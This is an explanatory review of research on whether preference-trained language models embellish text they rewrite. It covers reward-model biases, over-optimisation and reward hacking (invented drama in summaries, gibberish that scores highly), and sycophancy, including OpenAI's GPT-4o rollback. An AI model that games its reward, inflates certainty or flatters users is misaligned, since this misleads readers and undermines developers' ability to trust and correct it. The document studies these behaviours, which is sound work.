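# Do preference-trained language models embellish factual material when they rewrite it?

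## What the question asks and the background it needs

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict the next word from very large collections of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them, and people increasingly use these assistants to paraphrase, summarise, simplify or lightly edit text they supply. Before releasing a model, developers usually use preference training to adjust it so that it produces the answers people choose over the alternatives. If people choose lively and confident prose, this training may teach a model to make a sober text livelier or more confident. It may also teach a model to make a text more sober or less confident.

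### Embellishment and plain error

Take an invented sentence from a health page:

> A study of 240 office workers in Leeds found that a short afternoon walk may bring a modest improvement in sleep.

A model asked to paraphrase it might return any of these:

- Faithful: "According to a study of 240 Leeds office workers, taking a short walk in the afternoon may improve sleep a little."
- Invented detail: "A study of 240 office workers in Leeds, many of whom had lain awake for years, found that a short afternoon walk may bring a modest improvement in sleep."
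- Stronger adjective: "A study of 240 office workers in Leeds found that a short afternoon walk may bring a remarkable improvement in sleep."
- Hedge removed: "A study of 240 office workers in Leeds found that a short afternoon walk brings a modest improvement in sleep."
- Plain error: "A study of 240 office workers in Leeds found that a short morning walk may bring a modest improvement in sleep."

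Embellishment is a change that makes a text more vivid, dramatic, certain or far-reaching than its source warrants. The list above contains three of its four forms: added detail (the sleepless years), intensified wording ("remarkable" for "modest") and certainty inflation (the missing "may"). The fourth is widened scope, as in "A short afternoon walk may bring people a modest improvement in sleep", which replaces 240 office workers in one city with people in general.

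The morning walk is an error, and it might matter more than a stray adjective to a reader who wanted to act on the study, but it doesn't make the finding sound more exciting. Embellishments do, though they can also be errors, since "remarkable" contradicts "modest". A user who asks for a livelier version has allowed some embellishment, so the question here concerns only models asked just to restate the material.

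The closest existing scheme to these four forms comes from research on science news. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired findings from scientific papers with the same findings in news stories and tweets. Annotators labeled each for causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism, which is language meant to arouse curiosity or emotion. In one pair, the paper reports a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting, while the retelling says that such talk by parents "could" cause eating disorders in kids. The retelling is broader in every respect, if moving from correlation to cause counts as broadening, but "could" makes it less certain than the original. Each form needs its own score because a sentence can embellish in one way while being more cautious in another.

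Model output can be just as mixed. *AgenticSum* (2026), a paper on summarising clinical records, gives the example of a patient whose headaches began ten days earlier and whose scan "raises the possibility" of a benign tumour, with laboratory results pending. The generated summary misreads the ten days and describes "a 10-year-old male". It also states that the tumour is benign, which is certainty inflation in a reassuring direction, and adds a spreading cancer that isn't in the record.

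An ordinary count of errors would lump these together, and some counts also treat them unequally. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of novels, has annotation rules that accept "tone smoothing" as harmless but treat a change from "talking" to "arguing" as an error. Under those rules, a summary that removed the feeling from a chapter could pass, while one that heightened it would fail. The rules are defensible for catching invented events, but they are a poor way to measure whether a model tends to heighten or tone down its source.

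### Faithfulness to the source

All these judgements compare a rewrite with its source, not with the outside world. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in the rewrite, whether or not the source is true. A faithful summary of a mistaken article therefore repeats the mistake. Researchers use different terms for this. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) use "factuality" to mean consistency with the input, and state that they do not mean universal truth. Many other researchers call any unsupported output a "hallucination".

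A rewrite can be unfaithful by contradicting its source or by adding to it. Dreyer and colleagues give an example of contradiction. They generated three summaries of a news article about a panda cub's first public appearance, each further from the article's wording than the one before. In the loosest summary, the cub was born on the day of its debut and the birth took five minutes. The two closer summaries were correct by their standard, though both turned the article's "five-minute explosion of cuteness" into a five-minute video. This made the language less excited than the article's, a change that a consistency test does not detect.

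Additions are harder to judge because some of them are true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss an article about a candidate for mayor of London that never gives the year of the election. One model's summary correctly added that it was 2016. They call this a factual hallucination and are inclined to allow it, because a good sports report, for example, draws on knowledge of the game. They acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this. Allowing true additions would have made little difference in their sample, where more than 90 per cent of additions were false, though the systems they tested are now very old.

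The strict reading works better for a question about embellishment. If later trials proved that afternoon walks improve sleep, "brings a modest improvement" would be true, but it would still credit the Leeds study with a firmer finding than it made. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes the certainty a text expresses from the truth of its claim, and both from calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The paper calls the preservation of expressed certainty "epistemic faithfulness". Its opening example is a chest X-ray report that offers a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation of what the image shows. A model's paraphrase drops the hedge and names the disease as the explanation. Even if the patient has the disease, the paraphrase expresses more certainty than the report did.

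Not every unfaithful addition embellishes, either. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) describes how models that rewrote patients' own accounts of their illnesses in a clinical style filled gaps with what such a document normally contains. In one group of accounts, 34 per cent of the rewrites added a numeric age that the original lacked. An age adds little drama, but such additions can still do harm. Each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer to a medical question by one percentage point. A study that counted every addition as embellishment would misclassify these routine details as dramatisation.

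### How preference training works

After its first training, on internet text, a language model only continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in several steps. An early OpenAI project, which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, shows these steps on a rewriting task.

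Training begins with example answers. OpenAI fine-tuned its models (trained them a little further) to imitate summaries that the posters had written themselves. A model at this stage usually becomes the reference model, a fixed baseline for measuring how much later training changes the model.

The next step is to collect paired comparisons. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, showed them two summaries of the same post at a time and asked which was better. Each answer records only which summary the rater preferred, so it doesn't show whether the rater chose it because it was livelier or because it was more accurate.

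From these choices developers train a reward model, which reads a source and a rewrite and returns a single number. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests in which the chance of one text beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores one point higher than another is preferred about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

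In the last step, the language model writes text, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) makes high-scoring text more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, because people supplied the comparisons. The model picks up whatever the raters favour, including preferences nobody meant to teach. OpenAI's raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and its models came to write summaries as long as the set-up allowed.

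The goal of this last step fits in one formula:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt (the instruction together with the source text), $y$ is a rewrite, and $D$ is the collection of prompts used in training. $\pi$ is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible rewrite of $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the rewrites that the model produces. $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows quickly when the trained model gives high probability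 to text that the reference model would almost never produce. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

If training has made a certain rewrite ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty on that rewrite is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of ten, or about 2.3$\beta$. That is 0.23 points of reward when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 1.15 points when $\beta$ is 0.5. If a flourish adds half a point to the reward model's score, the gain exceeds the penalty in the first case but not in the second.

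The formula has no term for faithfulness. The source text enters through $r(x,y)$, so an unsupported embellishment lowers the reward only if the raters tended to notice such embellishments and mark them down. The KL penalty doesn't enforce accuracy either. It keeps the model's output close to the reference model's, so if the example answers were already embellished, a large $\beta$ helps to keep the model's rewrites embellished too.

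Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It uses the exact solution to the formula above to express the reward in terms of the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to a text. DPO then trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. As before, $\beta$ controls how far the trained model moves from the reference model. Because only the gap between the two texts matters, the probability of the chosen text can fall as long as that of the rejected text falls more. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to kinds of text found in neither the chosen nor the rejected texts.

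Both methods are open to over-optimisation, in which a model is trained so hard against an imperfect reward that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. Exploiting a reward's flaws in this way is called reward hacking. OpenAI deliberately caused over-optimisation by weakening the KL penalty. In one of the posts, an athletic 28-year-old man wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. In the over-optimised summary, he is "stubbornly" putting the hobby off and harming his progress "both personally and academically", and the text ends with swearing. None of that is in the post. This is embellishment by any definition, and it shows that a reward model can give high scores to invented drama. But the summary is also close to gibberish and results from far more optimisation than a developer would knowingly apply, so it is weak evidence of how a normally trained model behaves.

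### Three questions and four views

The title question has three parts. The first is whether models embellish when they rewrite, and we can answer it by counting the embellishments in a sample of rewrites.

To show whether models embellish more often than they understate, a measure has to count strengthened and weakened claims separately. A model that strengthens the claim in 20 rewrites out of 100 and weakens it in another 20 often misstates certainty, but it isn't biased in either direction. If it strengthens 30 and weakens 10, it alters the same number of claims but is biased toward embellishment.

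Even a strong bias would not show that preference training caused it. The cleanest evidence would compare one model just before and just after preference training, with the same sources and instructions. Comparing a finished assistant with its base model is a much weaker test, because the assistant has also been through other training. According to Lambert, the makers of leading models now run many rounds of training, which can include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and merging several specialist models into one. The preferences also often come from another language model rather than from people, as in most of the popular public datasets for DPO.

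There are four competing views on whether preference training causes embellishment. The first is that training for approval rewards it. Supporters of this view can cite *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study in which RLHF made assistants more prone to disregard the truth. The second is that the cause is engagement signals, which are rewards based on what an audience clicks, votes for or shares. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the choices of simulated audiences, and one of the outputs was a social media post that inflated the death toll in a news article. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) argue for a third view in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, that preference training has the opposite effect and strips emotion out of summaries. The fourth is that models pick up the habit from the human writing they learn from. Wührl and colleagues found that in such writing,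 reports of scientific findings are typically more sensational than the papers behind them.

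## The case that training for approval rewards embellishment

A rater can quickly see which of two rewrites is livelier, but checking whether a rewrite is faithful means finding the matching passage in the source and comparing the wording. Raters who work through many comparisons for little pay will sometimes skip that step. When they do, a lively but unfaithful rewrite gets credit for its liveliness and no penalty for departing from the source.

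The argument doesn't need raters who enjoy being misled, because an embellished rewrite can win even when raters strongly dislike any invention they notice. Suppose one rewrite of the invented study of Leeds office workers is faithful, while another adds that many of the workers "had lain awake for years". Suppose also, using made-up figures, that raters who miss the addition choose the embellished version 65 per cent of the time because it reads better, and that raters who spot it choose that version only 10 per cent of the time. If one rater in twenty spots the addition, the embellished version wins 62 per cent of comparisons. It loses its majority only when more than 27 per cent of raters spot the addition.

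### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A 62 per cent preference sounds too weak to change much. The mathematics of preference training shows why it might not be. For a single source text $x$, we can rewrite the training objective, average reward minus KL penalty, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}\big),$$

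where

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible rewrites. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the model, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^{*}$. So $\pi^{*}$ is the best possible model under this objective. It takes the probability that the reference model gave each rewrite, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

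Now let $v(y)$ be any trait we can measure in a rewrite, such as the number of vivid details that the source doesn't support. Differentiating the average of $v$ under $\pi^{*}$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[v]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[v\,r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[v]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^{*}}(v,r).$$

The covariance is positive if, among rewrites of the same source, those with more of the trait tend to score higher. Lowering $\beta$, which loosens the penalty, raises the average amount of the trait if the covariance is positive and reduces it if the covariance is negative. In theory, then, people who think approval training causes embellishment and people who think it makes prose plainer disagree about the sign of this covariance.

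Suppose the reference model embellishes 10 per cent of its rewrites, and every embellished rewrite scores half a point more than every plain one. In the Bradley-Terry model, a half-point difference corresponds to the same 62 per cent preference. The odds of an embellished rewrite start at 1 to 9. At $\beta=0.25$ the formula multiplies them by $e^{0.5/0.25}$, or about 7.4, which raises the probability of embellishment to 45 per cent. If raters instead prefer plain rewrites, and embellished ones score half a point less, the probability falls to about 1.5 per cent.

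| β | Share embellished if embellishment gains 0.5 | Share embellished if embellishment loses 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.07% |

Real training doesn't follow this table exactly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for the optimum and tests how close training comes to it, using an automatic sentiment score as the reward. After two million training samples the models were still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size. The paper sets $\beta$ at 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At 0.03, the half-point advantage would in theory leave almost no plain rewrites.

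The trained model's rate of embellishment also depends heavily on the reference model, because reweighting can only amplify behaviour the reference model already shows. If the reference model never embellishes, the trained model won't either. With a reference model that embellishes one rewrite in 10,000, training at $\beta=0.1$ would raise the rate to only about 1.5 per cent.

The covariance between embellishment and approval can also be positive when raters have no preference for embellishment. If embellished rewrites tend to be longer and raters favour length, embellishment rises along with length. The sign can also change during training. Raters might enjoy the first flourish but tire of the fifth, in which case training would increase embellishment for a while and then hold it steady.

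### Two early experiments at OpenAI

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on people's preferences for vivid description. They showed labellers passages from a corpus of books, each with four possible continuations, and asked them to choose the "most vividly descriptive" one. The instructions counted physical details, such as how a scene looks, sounds or smells. After 5,000 such choices, the trained model's continuations beat the untrained model's 86 per cent of the time. In one passage, a character named Ailia looks behind her to make sure that nobody is following. The untrained model continued with "There were no signs of anyone." The trained model wrote "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight", and added that her body was tense. Adding moonlight is fine in a novel, but it would be an invention in a paraphrase of a police report.

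Preference training can make a model's writing more vivid with very little data. But Ziegler and colleagues had asked for vivid writing, and the continuations had no source text to be faithful to.

With summaries, the same method had nearly the opposite result. Here the instructions asked for accuracy and said that a summary is bad if it includes information missing from the text. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the paper calls "smart copiers". They copied 71 per cent of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts, and 98 per cent of those in their summaries of news, whole from the source. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of each from the untrained model.

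Ziegler and colleagues suspect that their raters rewarded faithfulness because they were hurried, so the result may not count against the argument about hurried raters. Checking whether a sentence is a copy is very quick, and raters who mainly looked for copying could work fast. The raters even preferred the copying models' summaries to those written by people, 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news.

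A model can't rely on copying when it paraphrases, because it has to change the wording. In a version of the experiment that comes closer to paraphrasing, the researchers first fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries, which taught it to use its own words, and then applied preference training. The model copied far less, and preference training barely improved its accuracy, from 8 to 11 accurate summaries out of 30 on Reddit posts and from 19 to 20 out of 30 on news. Those samples are tiny. Most of the mistakes were plain errors, such as swapped names and wrongly merged sentences, so they show that raters accepted unfaithful paraphrases, but not that raters preferred dramatic ones.

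The following year, OpenAI supervised its labellers more closely in the summarisation project described earlier, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

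"Learning to summarize from human feedback" provides the best early evidence against the claim that training for approval rewards embellishment. Labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7 on several scales, including accuracy, which the paper defines in effect as faithfulness, the degree to which the post states what the summary states. Models with preference training scored higher on accuracy than models that had only imitated example summaries, though their largest gain was in coverage, or how much of the important information they included. However, the raters were the same sort of people whose approval the models had learned to win, so they could miss the same embellishments in evaluation that labellers had missed in training.

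The reward model could also detect some unfaithfulness directly. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. But when an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 63 per cent of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76 per cent of the time. This gap is relevant to embellishment because removing an unsupported flourish usually shortens a text.

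Over-optimising for the reward made the summaries stranger. The one about the would-be gymnast who "stubbornly" put off his hobby is among several in the paper's appendix with similar charged wording. A landlord with a broken fridge to repair, a flatmate in a rent dispute and a person looking for work all behave "stubbornly" too. People ask about someone's scars "insistently", and a girlfriend snoops "obsessively". Nearly all the summaries end with swearing and a plea for help. The posts have little in common, so the wording almost certainly came from the training rather than the posts.

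By this stage, however, labellers disliked the summaries. They had thought light optimisation improved the models, but with heavy optimisation the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. The charged adjectives are therefore evidence of an error in the reward model rather than evidence that people wanted them.

### What raters miss

The premise about raters is easier to test directly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or with caution and uncertainty. Crowdworkers marked the errors they saw, and the researchers then checked a sample more carefully. One category of error was inconsistency with the request, which for a news summary means misrepresenting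 the article.

| Tone of the output | Inconsistency marked by crowdworkers | Inconsistency found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction on tone | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the outputs became more assertive, crowdworkers marked fewer inconsistencies while the researchers found more. If we treat everything the crowdworkers marked as a true error, they caught roughly a third of the inconsistencies in the outputs written with no instruction on tone and about one in seven in the assertive ones. In the invented example about the Leeds workers, training rewards embellishment as long as fewer than 27 per cent of raters spot it. With real raters, a confident tone might reduce the share who spot an embellishment from above such a threshold to below it.

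The researchers checked only 300 outputs across five styles of instruction, so the rise in true inconsistency from 15.2 to 19.3 per cent amounts to about two outputs and could easily be due to chance. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much too large to be due to chance. Hosking and colleagues also had a separate group score overall quality, and inconsistency lowered these scores far less than a refusal to answer did.

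Assertiveness correlated with higher quality scores (0.68). The direction of cause is unclear, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, because good answers may sound more assertive. Their instruction to be cautious also made models refuse nearly a quarter of requests, which would lower their ratings regardless of tone. The study therefore strongly supports the claim that raters overlook unfaithfulness in confident prose, but gives weaker support to the claim that they reward the confidence. Its evidence is more about inflated certainty than added drama, and two of its three tasks did not involve rewriting.

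Preference datasets let researchers study phrasing across many more choices. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, October 2026) investigates why constructions such as "X rather than Y" have become so common in research papers. Part of the answer comes from four public collections of paired responses, two judged by people and two by language models. Holding length constant, the paper estimates how containing a phrase changed a response's odds of being chosen.

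The pattern most relevant to embellishment is the emphatic "not only X but Y", which heightens a claim. It raised a response's odds of being preferred in all four collections, by 41 and 13 per cent in the two with human judges and by 39 and 14 per cent in the two with model judges. In the Bradley-Terry model, odds of 1.41 correspond to a reward advantage of 0.34. At $\beta=0.1$, the reweighting formula would multiply the phrase's odds of appearing by about 31. Odds of 1.13 would multiply them by only 3.4, so the outcome is sensitive to small differences in preference. Zamaraeva and colleagues warn that responses containing these phrases may differ in other ways that judges like. The prompts were also general requests to an assistant, for which emphasis need not misrepresent any source.

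### What reward models score highly

A reward model's scores can also differ from what raters want. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this difference for five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, they used a language model to produce two answers to the same question that differed, as far as possible, only in that trait. They compared people's choices with those of four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges.

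The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. In these controlled pairs, people mildly disliked the traits on average. The correlation between a trait and their choice was −0.12, but for a reward model it was +0.36, so the covariance in the formula had the opposite sign. If this happened with vivid detail, a developer could hire patient raters who disapproved of every embellishment and still train a model to embellish.

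The training data may help explain such gaps. When only one of two responses in the four reward models' training data used technical jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. This preference is slight and may reflect other qualities of those responses, such as expertise. Yet on the controlled pairs, the reward models disagreed with people about jargon more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models exaggerated a weak pattern in the data.

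But none of the five traits is vividness, and two of them, jargon and vagueness, tend to work against it. The study's example of jargon, that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", is not dramatic. Its vague answers replace a few specific claims with many general ones. A reward model that favors vague answers would not encourage an invented detail about sleepless office workers, and might encourage a rewrite that dropped the real details. The study's strongest results therefore show that reward models can be badly wrong about style, but don't establish whether they favor embellishment.

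Rewards for length may explain embellishment better, because adding a detail adds words. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested this on 424 sentences from research papers, each containing a "rather than" clause. Four reward models scored each sentence in three versions: as written, with the clause deleted, and with the clause replaced by another of the same length that drew no contrast. All four scored the original above the shortened sentence. The replacement clause alone produced between 54 and 70 per cent of that gain, so most of the gain came from having an extra clause. If this holds for rewriting, a model could learn to add unsupported details even if drama itself were not rewarded. FLAME, a 2024 project on factual accuracy, similarly attributes some invented facts to rewards that favour longer and more detailed answers.

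A preference for length would favour added detail, but it cannot explain every form of embellishment. Replacing "modest" with "remarkable" leaves the word count unchanged. Removing a hedge, as when "may bring" becomes "brings", shortens the sentence, so a preference for length would, if anything, discourage it.

The preference for length also varies between reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between wrong and correct solutions to school mathematics problems, then repeated the test with the correct solutions padded from about 170 words to 480. Padding helped the correct solutions with an older model but hurt them with several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length. Three of the four newer models also appear in the "rather than" experiment, so the same model may well score a sentence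 higher for an extra clause and a solution lower for 300 extra words. Embellishment in a short paraphrase is closer to the extra clause.

The evidence from reward models is more consistent for certainty inflation. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers to factual and mathematical questions. All five reward models scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, although ideally the hedged ones would score higher. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

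Training on such rewards clearly encourages a model to sound confident. It is less clear whether the model would also remove the "may" from a summary of the Leeds study, because that hedge is the researchers' and part of the content the user asked the model to restate. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses the assistant's own doubt, which a user may reasonably find unhelpful. A reward model could penalise that kind of hedge without penalising hedges from the source. Fein and colleagues supplied no source texts, so their experiment cannot show whether this happens.

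There is some evidence that biases in reward models carry over to the language models they train. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that editing a reward model to rely less on surface traits made the resulting language models less wordy and less sycophantic. But Zamaraeva and colleagues found a case where the expected change did not appear. They had successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, write research papers from titles and abstracts. In Tülu 3's preference data, the phrase "rather than" raised a response's odds of being preferred by 9 per cent, so the formula would predict some increase in its use after preference training. But the rate fell from 0.44 to 0.22 uses per thousand words in papers based on 2026 abstracts. It rose from 0.04 to 0.09 in those based on 2019 abstracts, though that is only a handful of uses in total. With so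 few instances, the experiment can't rule out a small effect, but it does show that inferring a model's habits directly from its raters' preferences is risky.

The case most needs a test that varies vividness alone while the rater can see the source. Each study described here supplies part of such a test. Ziegler and colleagues varied vividness without a source. Hosking and colleagues had sources for their news summaries, but they varied assertiveness. Bharadwaj and colleagues built matched pairs for five other traits. Their method would extend to vividness, using pairs of rewrites with the same length and the same hedges, one of which contains a vivid detail that the source lacks. Showing the source to only some raters would reveal how much of any preference remains when raters can check the rewrites against it, and scoring the same pairs with reward models would give the sign of the covariance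 directly.

### The comparison with sycophancy

Supporters of the case can also point to sycophancy, where the link between approval and inaccuracy is better established. Sharma and colleagues found that preference models often score answers that agree with the user higher than correct ones. Fein and colleagues later found the same problem in recent reward models. They used only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models favoured the wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. The older model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58 per cent.

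On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside several other changes. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in standard evaluations and trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

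The episode makes embellishment more plausible because it shows that rewarding approval can noticeably change how a leading model responds, and that a developer can miss the change when nobody is measuring it. A drift towards slightly livelier paraphrases would be harder to notice than open flattery, since a user would have to compare the paraphrase with the original to see it.

But according to the post-mortem, the ordinary reward had been limiting sycophancy, so the episode hardly shows that all preference training pushes in the same direction. A thumbs-up is also something between a rater's considered judgement and an engagement signal, because the people who click it are reacting to an answer, usually without instructions or any duty to check it. The rollback may therefore support the view that engagement causes the problem at least as well as it supports the view that approval does.

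The analogy with sycophancy is weakest on the point most relevant to rewriting, because a model can be sycophantic only when it has something to agree with, such as an opinion, a plan or a mistaken answer. A user who pastes in a news article and asks for a paraphrase has expressed no view about it, so the model would probably please them most by following the instruction and keeping the meaning. Sycophancy and embellishment might overlap when the text is the user's own. Someone who asks for a light edit of a job application or a research abstract may be pleased that the model changed "contributed to" to "led", and may give it a thumbs-up. But that user also knows the facts better than any hired rater, and so is well placed to notice the change and reject it.

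## The case that engagement, not approval, drives embellishment

Supporters of this view think that whether a model embellishes depends on the kind of feedback it gets. A rater who compares two summaries has instructions, usually has the source, and may mark a summary down for hype. Someone scrolling through a news feed has no such instructions and clicks on a headline before reading the article, so the click counts even if the headline oversold the article.

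Embellishment could lower a rater's score and still raise the number of clicks, and some developers train on both kinds of signal, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that embellishing a rewrite costs it half a point on a quality score but earns it one point on an engagement score. If engagement has weight $w$ in the combined reward and quality has weight $1-w$, the embellished rewrite has an advantage of

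$$\Delta(w) = w - 0.5(1-w) = 1.5w - 0.5,$$

which is positive once $w$ exceeds one third. In the earlier example, where training on quality alone at $\beta=0.25$ cut embellishment from 10 per cent of rewrites to 1.5 per cent, equal weights would instead raise it to 23 per cent, and engagement alone to 86 per cent.

### What people click on

The best evidence on human readers comes from Upworthy, a website known in the 2010s for emotional headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story and showed each one to a random group of visitors. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed about 105,000 of these headlines, which drew about 5.7 million clicks from 370 million views. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, while positive words lowered it.

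That is a small effect. At the average click rate in these experiments, one more negative word would raise clicks from about 154 to 158 per 10,000 views. A negative word isn't an embellishment if the story is bad news. The experiments show which wording attracts clicks, but not whether it was less faithful to the story.

Accurate detail can also attract readers. In an example from The New York Times, the headline "$2 Billion Worth of Free Media for Trump" attracted almost three times as many readers as "Measuring Trump's Media Dominance". The more popular headline is more vivid mainly because it is more specific. A model that learned from such cases might pull striking facts from an article rather than invent them, at least when the article contained some.

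### Early headline systems

The New York Times example appears in *Clickbait?* by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), who set out to train a model to write sensational headlines for Chinese news. To score sensationalism automatically, they first trained a small classifier to tell sensational headlines from dull ones. They used about 175,000 Tencent News headlines that had drawn many comments as the sensational examples, and headlines written by a summarisation model, which they assumed would lose the excitement of the original, as the dull ones. The classifier was right on 65 per cent of 100 new headlines that people had labelled, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

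Rewarding a headline generator with this score alone led to reward hacking, in which the generator produced gibberish that the classifier rated highly. The classifier gave 0.99996 out of 1 to "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction". It had learned to separate popular human headlines from a summariser's headlines, and neither group contained gibberish, so its scores for gibberish were meaningless.

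Xu and colleagues fixed this by mixing the reward with imitation of human headlines, in proportions that varied from article to article. If $\alpha$ is the classifier's score for the headline a person wrote, the training loss was

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{imitation}}.$$

The model mostly copied the human headline's style when that headline was already sensational, and mostly optimized for the reward when it was dull. The researchers also had to discard the dullest training headlines, because otherwise the reward dominated and some unnatural phrases reappeared.

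Ten annotators then judged headlines for 50 articles. They called 60.8 per cent of the trained model's headlines sensational, compared with 42.6 per cent for the same generator trained only to imitate and 57.8 per cent for the human originals. The difference between the trained model's headlines and the human ones is within the range of chance, so the training roughly restored the sensationalism that imitation had lost. For an article about black spots in photographs from a Nikon camera, both models produced headlines that reported the spots, but the trained model added "In Serious Trouble!" at the front.

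The researchers didn't ask the annotators whether the headlines were accurate. They checked relevance by counting words shared with the human headline, and the trained model did about as well as the imitating one. But a headline can keep all the shared words and still add an exclamation about serious trouble.

Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Attractive or Faithful?*, tried to protect faithfulness directly. Their system picked a sentence from a Daily Mail or CNN article and rewrote it as a headline. The reward was the sum of two scores, one for overlap with the editor's headline and one from a predictor of whether a headline would draw more comments than the median. They used comments instead of clicks because only the owners of news sites can see clicks.

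In a survey of 73 people, respondents preferred to click on the system's headline over one from a comparable system trained without the popularity score in 236 of 374 choices, or 63 per cent. (The abstract's figure of 71 per cent appears to be the relative gain, 236 choices against 138.) They judged the two systems' headlines relevant about equally often. This is modest evidence that a developer can reward headlines for attracting attention without making them less relevant.

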